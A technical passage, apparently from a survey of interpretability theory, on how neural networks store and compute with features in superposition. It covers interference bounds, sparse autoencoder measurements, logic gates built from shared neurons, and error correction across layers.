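the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is at most δ. Now set μ = ε/k. Each of the k active features then contributes less than ε/k to any reading of another feature, and the total interference stays below ε even if all the contributions have the same sign.

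The lower bound must hold for every choice of directions and readout vectors. The proof assumes that a narrower layer works and derives a contradiction.

1. Say that two features interfere if the readout of one responds to the other with a strength above ε/k. No readout can respond this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of the responses would have the same sign, and an input that activated just those k features would shift the reading by more than ε.
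2. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If no two features in a group of n interfere, the rank must be at least of order k² log n / (ε² log(k/ε)). But the rank of M is at most d. If d is smaller than this, every group of n features contains an interfering pair.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between every two that interfere. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every group of n points contains a connected pair. With n = m/(4k + 1), there are so many lines that at least one readout must respond strongly to 2k other features, which step 1 rules out.

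The rank–trace floor could replace Alon's theorem in step 2, since some pair in any group much larger than d must overlap by about 1/√d. The resulting width would be of order k²/ε², without the dependence on the number of features that Alon's theorem adds.

Neurons also have a bias and an activation function, but Garg and colleagues show that these do not change the result. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1, and that the readout only has to put present features above a threshold and absent ones below it. If a feature gives a reading of 1 when it is active alone, its threshold must be below 1. But if the layer is too narrow, then by the same argument, some k other features together push the reading above 1 while the feature is absent. A function like the ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it cannot separate inputs that a threshold could not. The result does not cover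 decoders with several layers.

Because readout vectors can be chosen freely, Garg and colleagues can construct a layer where all the feature directions nearly coincide, all the readout vectors nearly coincide, and each feature's direction is almost perpendicular to its own readout vector. They add one large common vector to every direction and a different one, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout vector. This hardly changes the readings, which depend only on overlaps between readout vectors and directions. A linear readout can ignore a component that all the vectors share, so Luisto's average overlap of 0.27 between GPT-2's input vectors is not necessarily a problem. Geometry like Garg and colleagues' cannot occur if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

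### Typical inputs and worst inputs

Garg and colleagues' result is a worst-case guarantee. In the typical case, the width only has to grow in proportion to k, as Frady and colleagues found in the theory of vector symbolic architectures, so the two results don't contradict each other.

For a randomly drawn combination of features, the interference adds up like a random walk, to about √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for random Gaussian directions and uses it to find the width that logic gates need. For a fixed length of the activation vector, the readings of the absent features are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). In the worst combinations, all k interference terms, each about 1/√d in size, have the same sign and sum to about k/√d. The table compares the two cases.

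| Active features | Error at d = 10,000, random signs | Error at d = 10,000, same sign | Width for an error of 0.1, random signs | Width for an error of 0.1, same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 4 | 40,000 | 16,000,000 |

With 100 active features, the typical error is still small, but some combinations of them give an absent feature the same reading as a present one.

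The logarithms come from the number of features. In the worst combination, the active features are the k out of m that overlap the given direction most. For random directions, each of these overlaps is about √(2 ln(m/k)/d), so keeping their sum below ε requires a width d of about 2k² ln(m/k)/ε². For a random combination, the largest error among the m readings is about √(2 ln m) times the typical error, so the required width is about 2k ln m/ε².

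Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved a guarantee of the typical kind. For random directions and any one set of k active features, with strengths of at most 1 that do not depend on the directions, all readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

and there is no other noise. Take a million features, ten of them active, ε = ½ and δ = 1%. This formula gives a width of about 1,530, while the construction of Garg and colleagues, which covers all sets at once, needs about 25,800. At GPT-3's width, Vompa's formula allows 80 active features and the other construction only 6. To get from one set to all sets, we have to multiply the chance of failure by the number of sets. The logarithm of that number is roughly k ln(m/k), and this is where the second factor of k comes from.

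In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) compared the two guarantees for a single readout. To identify which of the 0-or-1 features are active, the readout takes the inner product with each feature's own direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. For randomly chosen active sets, it succeeds with high probability when k is well below d/log m. This requires directions that cover the space evenly, with little overlap between any two, but they need not be random. If the readout has to work for every active set, k can only be of order √d.

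The overlaps also give an exact worst-case test for any known set of unit-length directions. For each feature, the test adds the k largest positive overlaps with other features to the sizes of the k − 1 most negative ones. The readout works for every set of up to k active features if and only if this total is below 1 for every feature. The positive overlaps determine how high an absent feature's reading can rise, and the negative overlaps determine how low a present feature's reading can fall.

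One example has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every overlap either 1/7 or −1/7. When k features are active, the worst-case interference on an active feature plus that on an inactive one is (2k − 1)/7. This total must be below 1 to guarantee a correct readout, so the readout works for every set of three active features but not for every set of four. It still correctly identifies all six active features in one plotted input.

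Neither guarantee fits a trained network exactly. Its inputs are not chosen to cause the most interference, but its features are correlated, so the combinations that interfere most can be more or less common than they would be by chance. The worst case matters more when someone is searching for inputs that a linear probe misreads.

### Measurements on trained models

Researchers do not know the true features of a language model, so they estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Its decoder matrix stores these directions, which are called its dictionary.

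A standard sparse autoencoder estimates feature strengths with a single linear readout and a simple nonlinearity. If a model packs its features too densely for linear access, a more powerful decoder should outperform this readout. Vompa tested this with decoders that correct their estimates over several steps. On CLIP, an image model, they raised the share of variance explained from 70% to about 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the share was already 99.9% and did not change. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions made its predictions worse, but a decoder that picks features one at a time reduced this damage by more than half. Another multi-step decoder did no better than the single readout, and did worse with more steps. These experiments measure reconstruction, not recovery of the true features, and Vompa says it is unknown how far language models rely on linear access.

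Borobia and colleagues instead compared released matrices with the rank–trace floor. Their analysis uses a quantity called leverage, which is roughly the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself. If S is the sum of the d × d matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ over all features, the leverage of feature i is

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ S⁻¹ wᵢ

Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and sum to d. The best linear readout that gives feature i a signal of 1 has a total squared interference of 1/hᵢ − 1. For the three directions at 120 degrees, each leverage is ⅔, so the total squared interference is ½, with ¼ from each of the other two features.

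The average interference equals the floor when all the leverages are equal, and any unevenness raises it. If every feature has a leverage of 0.1, the total squared interference is 9 for each. If half the features have 0.05 and half have 0.15, the mean leverage is still 0.1, but the totals are 19 and 5.7, and their average is 12.3, or 37% above the floor.

They applied this to 40 matrices from five model families. Twenty-four were decoders of sparse autoencoders. The other 16 came from inside a language model, and each of their columns is the direction in which one neuron writes its output. They scaled every column to length one and assumed the best linear readout. All 40 matrices had more interference than a random code of the same shape. Their interference was 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the floor, compared with 1.0000 to 1.0005 times for the random codes.

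The ratio depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. It was highest at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, but only 1.0178 at that model's last layer. For one layer of Pythia-160m, the ratio stayed near 1.07 as the dictionaries grew from 5 to 85 features per dimension.

The excess could have come from the way people train sparse autoencoders. To check, Borobia and colleagues compared two sets of dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI had made with the same recipe, one for ten layers of SmolLM2-135M and one for the same layers of a copy with random, untrained weights. The dictionaries for the untrained copy had ratios of 1.0038 to 1.0065, close to the floor, and the trained model's dictionary had a higher ratio at every layer. This suggests that the excess reflects what the model has learned, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

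The added interference is modest on average. Even the highest ratio, 1.2018, raises the typical overlap by only about 10%. A random code with the same number of features would have that much interference in about 3,400 dimensions, rather than Qwen3-8B's 4,096.

Borobia and colleagues also calculated a number of active features for each matrix at which at least one feature must become unreadable by any linear readout with a threshold. The released matrices reached this point with 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than random codes of the same shape. They caution that these limits are worst cases, set by the least readable feature and the least favourable inputs, and do not describe what fails in ordinary use. The limits depend on the same leverages as the ratios, so they are not independent evidence. The team did not test whether the ratios or the limits predict how well a dictionary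 works in practice. Some columns may belong to features that never activate, which affect the leverages but not the autoencoder's output.

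## Computing logic gates on superposed features

The results so far concern recovering features that a layer already holds, but a network also has to combine them into new ones. For example, the feature "this is a French contract" is the AND of "French" and "contract", so it is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. A layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of its features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, as long as few features are on at once.

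### One neuron for each pair

If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron computes their AND exactly:

AND(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The AND of two binary features is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The expression in brackets is −1 when both features are off, 0 when one is on and 1 when both are on, and the ReLU changes the −1 to 0. Linear combinations of x₁, x₂ and AND give other gates. OR is x₁ + x₂ − AND, and exclusive or (XOR, one but not both) is x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND.

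The ReLU is essential here too. With any linear readout, even one with an added constant, the readings for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the readings for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For AND, these sums should be 1 and 0, so at least one of the four readings must be wrong by at least ¼. A threshold can still detect when both features are on, but errors of ¼ quickly make any sum of several ANDs unreliable.

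The drawback of this method is that it needs a neuron for every pair of features, which comes to about 500 billion neurons for a million features. An input with ten active features would turn on only 45 of them.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how far neurons can be shared when computing the AND of each pair of features, a task they call universal AND. They require a worst-case guarantee that a fixed linear readout for each pair comes within ε of the correct AND on every input with at most k active features.

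They require accuracy, not just a threshold that separates the two cases, because the next layer may be unable to use features that are only separable. In their example, the input is a point in a square, and the two features are the signs of its coordinates. A threshold reads each feature perfectly, but some points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. No single layer, however wide, can produce activations from which a linear threshold reads the AND of the two features.

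### Sharing neurons between pairs

The universal-AND layer takes basis-aligned inputs, so each of the m features has its own input dimension. Only the outputs are in superposition.

1. Connect each neuron to each input with probability p, independently. A connection has weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron with c active inputs among its connections then outputs c − 1, or 0 if c is 0.
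3. To read the AND of features i and j, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

A neuron in this layer detects that at least two of its inputs are on, but not which two. Averaging over the neurons connected to both i and j narrows this down, because those neurons have few other inputs in common.

A small example with eight inputs and 14 neurons shows how the averaging works. It replaces the random connections with a balanced arrangement in which each neuron connects to four inputs, every pair of inputs shares three neurons, and every three inputs share exactly one. The 14 neurons cover all 28 pairs of inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 share the neurons connected to {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 7, 8}, and the average of these three neurons' outputs is the reading of the AND of inputs 1 and 2.

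| Active inputs | Neuron {1, 2, 3, 4} | Neuron {1, 2, 5, 6} | Neuron {1, 2, 7, 8} | Reading of 1 AND 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ⅔ |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With up to three active inputs, a true AND always gives a reading of at least 1 and a false one at most ⅔, so a threshold between them gets all 28 pairs right. With four active inputs, the layer can fail. In the last row, input 2 is off, but each of the three neurons has one active input besides input 1, so the reading is the same as for a true AND.

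Suppose a neuron in the random layer connects to both i and j, and to r other inputs that are active. Its contribution to the reading depends on how many of i and j are on.

| State of i and j | Output of the neuron | Average reading | With p = 0.01 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 + r | 1 + (k − 2)p | 1.08 |
| One on | r | (k − 1)p | 0.09 |
| Neither on | r − 1, or 0 if r = 0 | about k²p²/2 | 0.005 |

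Errors can only raise the reading, so it never falls below 1 when the AND is true. The main risk is a false positive when only one of the two features is on, because that feature cancels the bias and any other active input makes the neuron fire. When neither feature is on, the neuron fires only if at least two other inputs are active.

A lower p reduces all these errors, but it also leaves fewer neurons to average. A pair of inputs shares about p²d neurons, where d is the number of neurons in the layer. If p²d is too small, some pairs will share no neurons, and others will share only neurons that happen to have the wrong connections.

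Suppose a layer has a million input features, a million neurons and p = 0.01, so that each pair of features shares about 100 neurons. With ten randomly chosen features active, a threshold of ½ almost never gives a wrong answer for any of the 500 billion pairs. The worst inputs are again much harder than typical ones. For any given pair, we can pick the nine other features that share the most neurons with it. If they are active together with one member of the pair, the false reading is about 0.7, which is above the threshold.

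### How wide the layer has to be

Hänni and colleagues set p = (log m)²/√d. Each pair then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons at any width, while three given inputs share only about (log m)⁶/√d. For a fixed k, this bounds the error by a constant times

- k² (log m)²/√d when one of the two features is on, and
- k³ (log m)⁴/d when neither is on.

They conclude that a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² is enough for every input with at most k active features. This width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning it grows as a power of log m, whereas the number of pairs grows as m².

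The bound is asymptotic and useless at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. With ε = 0.1, dividing by ε² raises this to 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as would be needed to give each pair of features its own neuron, and the formula omits an unknown constant. The proof does not show that this much width is necessary, and the example with a million neurons suggests that typical inputs need far less.

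In the middle of a network, the inputs are usually also in superposition. Each neuron can then use linear readouts of its features instead of the features themselves. This needs no extra layer, because the readouts and the random connections are both linear and combine into a single weight matrix. But each neuron adds up the interference in all the readouts it uses, even when none of those features is on.

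With a connection probability of about 1/√d, a neuron uses about m/√d readouts, each with an error of about √(k/d). If the signs are random, these errors add up to about √(mk)/d^(3/4). Keeping the total well below 1 requires a width d of order (mk)^(2/3). This matches the m^(2/3) in the abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper, but their theorem for superposed inputs gives a smaller width, of order √m/ε² up to logarithmic factors. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000, before constants and logarithmic factors.

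The same design can compute ANDs of n features. With a bias of 1 − n, a neuron fires only when at least n of its inputs are on. The connections must be denser, with p = (log m)²/d^(1/n), so that n given inputs still share enough neurons. Any yes-or-no function of a few features is a weighted sum of such ANDs, so one layer can make the output of every small logic circuit readable, though the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. The next section covers deeper circuits, which need several layers and a way to correct errors between them.

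### Random layers already compute every AND

These layers depend on deliberately chosen weights, but Hänni and colleagues also show that a layer with purely random weights makes every pairwise AND linearly readable.

A linear readout can recover the AND of features i and j from a layer of ReLU neurons with random Gaussian weights and no biases. It adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights from i and j have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result.

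If feature i is off, its weights don't affect any neuron's output. Whether each neuron's output is added or subtracted still depends on the sign of i's weight for that neuron. Because that sign is unrelated to the output, the total averages zero. The same is true if j is off.

If both features are on, their contributions reinforce each other in neurons where their weights have the same sign and partly cancel in the rest. The reinforced contributions are larger, but they are negative as often as positive, so they would average zero without the ReLU. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, the neurons with reinforced contributions have a higher average output than the rest, and the total is positive. Rescaling sets this total to 1.

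For a fixed k, the error shrinks as 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. With basis-aligned inputs, the typical error is, by direct calculation, about 4/√d for two active features and 27/√d for ten. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, these errors are about 0.04 and 0.27.

The result also covers superposed inputs, as long as their activation vectors have about the same length. If the lengths vary, two extra layers can even them out. For a fixed k, the number of features can then grow as any fixed power of the width. A random layer therefore needs less width than either bound for the designed layer when m is large enough.

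This makes results from linear probes harder to interpret. Even if a probe can read "French and contract" from a layer, the network may never have learned to use that combination, because the random mixing of its weights might be enough to make it readable. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why, as Sam Marks observed in 2024, probes can read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models. They also warn that many features found by sparse autoencoders may play no part in the model's computation. Shi and colleagues point out that showing a model relies on a readable feature requires evidence about what happens downstream.

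### Exact thresholds for a random code

The bounds above leave out the constants, so we cannot use them to determine whether a particular layer is wide enough. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds the constants for a simpler arrangement. This is the same work as *The Ball and the Box*, mentioned in the previous section for its exact distribution of readings.

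In their model, a vector of width d holds m yes-or-no features along random Gaussian directions, and a random k of them are on. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which reads the vector directly. Because d does not count these units, the model isolates the width needed to read the inputs, whereas Hänni and colleagues count the neurons that hold the outputs.

The unit for features i and j adds the linear readings of the two features. Without interference, the sum would be 0, 1 or 2. The AND counts as true if the sum exceeds a threshold between 1 and 2, which Li and colleagues call the bias. The obvious choice is the midpoint, 3/2.

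Success has two natural definitions. The first is that the expected number of wrong outputs, over all the pairs, goes to zero as the layer grows. The second is that the probability of having no wrong outputs goes to one. The first implies the second, because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the expected number of errors. The reverse is not true, because a rare failure can involve a huge number of errors at once.

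The width needed for error-free output depends on the most extreme readings. The interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). Among the k active features, the largest deviation is about λ₁ = √(2 ln k) standard deviations. Among the m − k inactive features, it is about λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)).

The most dangerous false AND combines the highest active feature with the highest inactive one. Its sum is

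1 + (λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/d)

This must stay below the threshold of 3/2, so the interference term must be less than ½, which requires d > 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)².

The most vulnerable true AND combines the two lowest active features, with a sum of 2 − 2λ₁√(k/d). At the midpoint threshold this pair has room to spare, because there are far fewer active features than inactive ones and their extremes are milder. It is better to raise the threshold and leave the same slack on both sides:

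threshold = 3/2 + ½(λ₀ − λ₁)√(k/d)

Some threshold works as long as the highest false sum is below the lowest true sum. This requires (3λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/d) < 1, or equivalently d > k(3λ₁ + λ₀)².

About k(m − k) pairs have exactly one active feature. With the midpoint threshold, each gives a false AND with probability roughly e^(−d/16k), so the expected number of errors vanishes only when d exceeds 16k ln(k(m − k)), which equals 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²). Optimising the threshold again lowers the requirement. The table lists all four widths. Its last two columns give the constant that multiplies k ln m, first for m = k⁴ (for example, 32 active features out of a million) and then in the limit where ln k is negligible compared with ln m.

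| Criterion | Threshold | Required width | Constant when m = k⁴ | Limiting constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors go to zero | Midpoint | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 20 | 16 |
| No errors, with high probability | Midpoint | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 18 | 8 |
| Expected errors go to zero | Optimised | 2k(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 13.3 | 4 |
| No errors, with high probability | Optimised | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 12.5 | 2 |

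The limiting constants differ by a factor of eight, but they apply only to extremely sparse inputs. When m = k⁴, the largest constant is 1.6 times the smallest, and most of the gain comes from the choice of threshold.

In the extremely sparse limit, the threshold strongly affects capacity. The number of features the code can support grows exponentially with d/k, so at a fixed width and k, a constant four times as large reduces that number to its fourth root. A code that could support a trillion features with the optimised threshold would support only a thousand with the midpoint.

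All four widths are sharp in the limit of large k, so slightly more width guarantees success and slightly less guarantees failure. At finite sizes the transition is gradual. Li and colleagues simulated k = 1,024 and m = k⁴ (about 1.1 trillion features) with the optimised threshold. Using exact normal quantiles for the extremes instead of λ₁ and λ₀, they put the centre of the transition at a width of about 273,000. Only 15% of their random draws were free of errors at that width. A 99% success rate requires about 1.54 times that width, and with k = 64 it requires 2.2 times the width at the corresponding centre.

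### Why errors come in bursts

The two criteria require different widths because the pairs share feature readings. If no two pairs had a feature in common, both criteria would require the same width. In the full set of pairs, each feature appears in m − 1 of them, so one extreme reading can make many outputs wrong.

In the simulated case at the centre of the transition, the threshold is about 1.62 and the highest reading among the 1,024 active features is typically about 1.19. An inactive feature then needs a reading of 0.43 to produce a false AND with that active feature, and on average only one of the 1.1 trillion inactive features reaches it. On about 2% of draws, however, the highest active reading is 1.25 or more. An inactive feature then needs only 0.37, and about 750 reach it, each producing a false AND.

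The names "ball" and "box" describe the same effect geometrically. Each pair with one active feature can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the deviations of its active and inactive features. If every pair had independent noise, the most extreme points would lie on a circle of radius √(λ₁² + λ₀²). Because the pairs share readings, the points instead form a grid inside a rectangle that extends λ₁ in one direction and λ₀ in the other. A pair fails when the sum of its two deviations is too large, which puts its point beyond a diagonal line. The rectangle's corners touch the circle, but the circle usually extends closer to the line. The expected count depends on the whole disc, but error-free output only requires the rectangle to stay clear of the line.

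The simulations show how much the measures can differ. Each row of this table uses 4,096 draws of new directions and active features, with k = 1,024, m = k⁴ and the optimised threshold. The error counts are calculated exactly, and dividing them by the 6 × 10²³ pairs gives the average error rate.

| Width | Draws with no error | Expected errors per draw | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164,032 | 0% | 2.5 million | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
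| 273,387 | 15.5% | 427 | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| 328,064 | 82.5% | 6.7 | 1 × 10⁻²³ |
| 369,072 | 97.3% | 0.33 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 410,081 | 99.8% | 0.018 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |

In the second row, fewer than one output in 10²¹ is wrong on average, yet 85% of draws contain at least one error. The average error rate is so low because almost every pair has no active feature, and these pairs are very easy to get right. At that width they contribute only about 10⁻⁵⁴ of the 427 expected errors. Li and colleagues prove that the average error rate goes to zero whenever d grows faster than k, however many features the code holds.

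A layer that did no computation and always output 0 would also score well on this measure. It would be wrong only on the roughly 520,000 pairs whose features are both on. Its average error rate would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is lower than the rate in the first row of the table.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how often the output is error-free. At a width of 369,072, the output was error-free on 3,984 of the 4,096 draws with the equal-slack threshold, 3,912 with the threshold that minimises the width for the expected count, and 2 with the midpoint threshold.

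Bursts also make the expected number of errors hard to measure. At the same width of 369,072, the simulated draws gave an estimate of 0.063, with a standard error of 0.011, but the true value is 0.33. Most of the expected errors come from draws too rare to appear in the sample. In an extreme test with m = k⁶⁴ and the midpoint threshold, none of the 4,096 draws had an error at a width where the expected number was 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

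The probability of having no errors is the appropriate measure when one wrong output ruins the result, while the expected number of errors is better when each wrong output does separate harm. Neither measure gives a guarantee for inputs chosen by someone who knows the feature directions. For very sparse inputs and the midpoint threshold, Li and colleagues prove that correct output on every input takes a width of order k² log m, which grows with k at the same rate as the worst-case bounds for reading single features.

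### Other activity, other gates and other codes

The vector in a real network also carries information that a given set of gates does not read. If this other activity is random and independent, it adds to the interference but not to the number of ways the gates can fail. In the width formulas, the leading factor k then has to count every active feature in the vector, while λ₁ and λ₀ stay the same. If the gates read only a quarter of the active features, every required width quadruples. The best threshold also moves further from the midpoint, so a threshold set without accounting for the other activity would be too close to it.

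Some gates, such as OR, are harder to read than AND. An OR unit must distinguish a sum of 1 from a sum of 0. It is most likely to give a false positive on the two highest inactive features, and most likely to miss a true case when the lowest active feature is paired with the lowest inactive one. Three extreme inactive readings therefore matter, compared with one for AND, and the optimised width for error-free output becomes k(λ₁ + 3λ₀)². In the extremely sparse limit, this is nine times the width that AND needs.

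These widths apply to random linear codes with one threshold unit per gate. Li and colleagues also describe a nonlinear code that needs only 2k values. It assigns each feature a distinct integer and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that is 0 at the integers of the active features and at least 1 at all the others. For any pair of features, the polynomial's two values therefore sum to 0 if both features are active and to at least 1 otherwise. A threshold unit can compute this sum from the coefficients. But the coefficients are very large and the margins tiny by comparison, so the code would not tolerate much noise.

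A network can also save width by recovering the features before combining them. Deciding whether each feature is on requires a width of only k(λ₁ + λ₀)², because each decision involves one noisy reading. Exact logic can then combine the resulting zeros and ones without further interference. When m = k⁴, this method needs 4.5 k ln m dimensions, compared with 12.5 k ln m for reading the ANDs directly. However, the saving disappears in the extremely sparse limit, and the network needs an extra step for the recovery.

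## How interference grows across layers and how it is removed

A single layer can compute many ANDs in superposition with only a small error in each. In a deep network, the next layer receives these errors in its input, adds its own interference and passes the combined error on. Whether the network still works after ten layers depends on how much each layer amplifies the errors it receives.

### Gain above and below one

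Let eₗ be the typical error after layer l. Suppose that each layer multiplies the incoming error by a gain g and adds a fresh error b:

eₗ₊₁ = g eₗ + b

The error levels off at b/(1 − g) if g is below 1 and grows exponentially if g is above 1. The table starts from an exact input and uses b = 0.02.

| Layer | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
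| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.27 |

All three networks have equally accurate first layers, but with a gain of 1.5 the error passes ½ at layer 7, and a threshold can no longer separate present features from absent ones. Independent errors partly cancel, so real growth is somewhat slower, but a gain above 1 still makes it exponential.

The AND layer that Hänni and colleagues designed can greatly amplify errors when its inputs are in superposition. Each neuron adds up about m/√d readings, where m is the number of features and d is the number of neurons, so its total error is about √(m/√d) times the error in one reading. With a million features and 10,000 neurons, the error grows by a factor of 100, and averaging over neurons removes only part of that increase. An earlier account of these designs, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation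 in Superposition*, leaves out how errors propagate.

### Why a gap between on and off matters

A layer can remove errors only if it can tell them from the signal. This is easy when every feature has a reading within ε of 0 or 1. The sum s of two such readings is at least 2 − 2ε when both features are on and at most 1 + 2ε otherwise. For ε = 0.1, these limits are 1.8 and 1.2, and two ReLUs give the exact AND:

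AND = (ReLU(s − 1.2) − ReLU(s − 1.8)) / 0.6

The result is 0 when s is at most 1.2 and 1 when s is at least 1.8, so the errors in the inputs disappear. The same method works for any ε below ¼.

Features that are only linearly separable may have no such gap. Linear separability requires only that a flat boundary (a hyperplane) divide the inputs with the feature from those without it. In the example of the square, where the two features are the signs of a point's coordinates, a tiny step across an axis can switch a feature on. A layer with finite weights stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, so it cannot send every point on one side to a reading near 1 and every point on the other side to one near 0.

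Hänni and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that no single layer can even let a threshold read the AND of these two features. This is incorrect. The smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both are, and three ReLUs compute it:

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

But this reading can still be arbitrarily close to zero, so even the slightest interference can flip the answer. Separability is therefore enough to combine features only when there is no noise. Features with a gap can be combined repeatedly even with noise.

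### The error-correction layer

When features are in superposition, a layer has fewer neurons than features, so it cannot round each feature separately. Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that rounds the neurons instead.

1. Connect each feature to each neuron with probability 1/√(dk), and give every connection a random weight of +1 or −1. Each feature then has about √(d/k) neurons.
2. At each neuron, add the linear readings of its connected features, multiplied by these weights. Without interference, the total is a whole number. It is 0 if none of the neuron's features is active and +1 or −1 if one is.
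3. Round the total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using a staircase function built from eight ReLUs.
4. To read a feature from the result, average the values of its neurons after multiplying each by the connection's sign.

Rounding removes the interference at any neuron where it is below ⅓. If the input errors are small enough for this to hold at every neuron, the output errors do not depend on them, so the layer has a gain of zero in the recurrence. The remaining output error comes from active features that share neurons, and is about √(k/d) up to a logarithmic factor.

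This tolerance determines how many features the layer can handle. Each neuron adds about m/√(dk) readings, so for a fixed k, the error in each reading must be below a constant times d^(1/4)/√m. Readings of superposed features typically have errors of at least about 1/√d. Both conditions can hold only if m is at most of order d^(3/2). Borobia and colleagues likewise trace the d^(3/2) scale to the tolerance of the error correction.

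At ordinary widths, the layer can slightly increase the error. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 20,000 features in random directions and four active features. Each reading has a typical error of 0.02, and each neuron adds 100 readings, so its typical total error is about 0.2. By direct calculation, the error exceeds ⅓ at about one neuron in ten. Rounding does not fully remove errors that large, so the typical error of a feature rises from 0.02 to about 0.025. With a million dimensions and two million features, the typical error at each neuron is only 0.06, and on most inputs every neuron rounds correctly.

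### Deep circuits in superposition

By alternating AND layers with error-correction layers, a network can carry out a long computation. Hänni and colleagues consider circuits with m gates at each level, where each gate has at most two inputs and at most k gates are on at any level. They conclude that a network of width

d ≈ m^(2/3) k²

up to logarithmic factors can emulate such a circuit with twice as many layers as the circuit has levels. The number of levels can be any fixed power of m.

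The guarantee covers all inputs that keep the circuit sparse, except for a share that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. Because the weights are random, the network is also likely to work on an unusual input if the input was chosen without knowledge of the weights. For constant k there are fewer than m^k possible inputs, so the same argument shows that some choice of weights works for all of them.

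The argument for this result is a proof sketch. The appendix gives more detail on the two kinds of layer. The AND layers need the circuit's gates to be divided into a small number of evenly balanced groups, but the appendix asserts without proof that this is possible for any circuit.

The factor of k² also limits the benefit. A width of m^(2/3)k² is smaller than m only if k, the number of active features, is below m^(1/6). For a million features, that limit is 10, even before accounting for constants and logarithms.

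The error-correction layer is similar to clean-up in a vector symbolic architecture. Both can remove an error entirely or make a definite mistake. But clean-up compares the vector with all m codes and returns one exact code. The layer has only about d neurons, handles all k active features at once, and leaves a small error in each because their codes overlap. The computer scientists Micah Adler and Nir Shavit instead use layers whose outputs contain no error.

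Rounding also requires a known set of permitted values. Hänni and colleagues analyse only features that are 0 or 1, and acknowledge that real networks may use continuous or dense ones. A layer cannot round the strength of a continuous feature without losing information.

### Packing small networks into a large one

The same ideas extend from logic gates to whole networks. Suppose we have T small networks, each with w neurons per layer and n parameters, and each input uses only k of the networks. Side by side, they would need Tw neurons per layer. A construction from 2024 fits them into one large network with about kTn parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Because a network's parameter count grows with the square of its width, the large network needs a width of about w√(kT). For 1,000 networks of width 10, with five active at once, this is about 700 neurons instead of 10,000, before constants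 and logarithms. The large network saves neurons but has about k times as many parameters as the small networks, which have Tn in total.

Two kinds of interference limit this construction.

- Read-in interference arises in the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each small network uses its own random set of directions in this stream. The sets overlap, so each small network also reads a little of what the active ones have written.
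- Read-out interference arises because the small networks share neurons. If two active networks use the same neuron, it receives conflicting inputs. The construction therefore copies each small neuron onto about log d large ones and averages their outputs. When few networks are active, most of the copies are correct.

Read-in interference is the larger of the two. Relative to the signal, it is about w√(kT)/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. It depends on all T networks, even though only k are active, because each large neuron carries weights from many inactive networks and these weights pick up noise.

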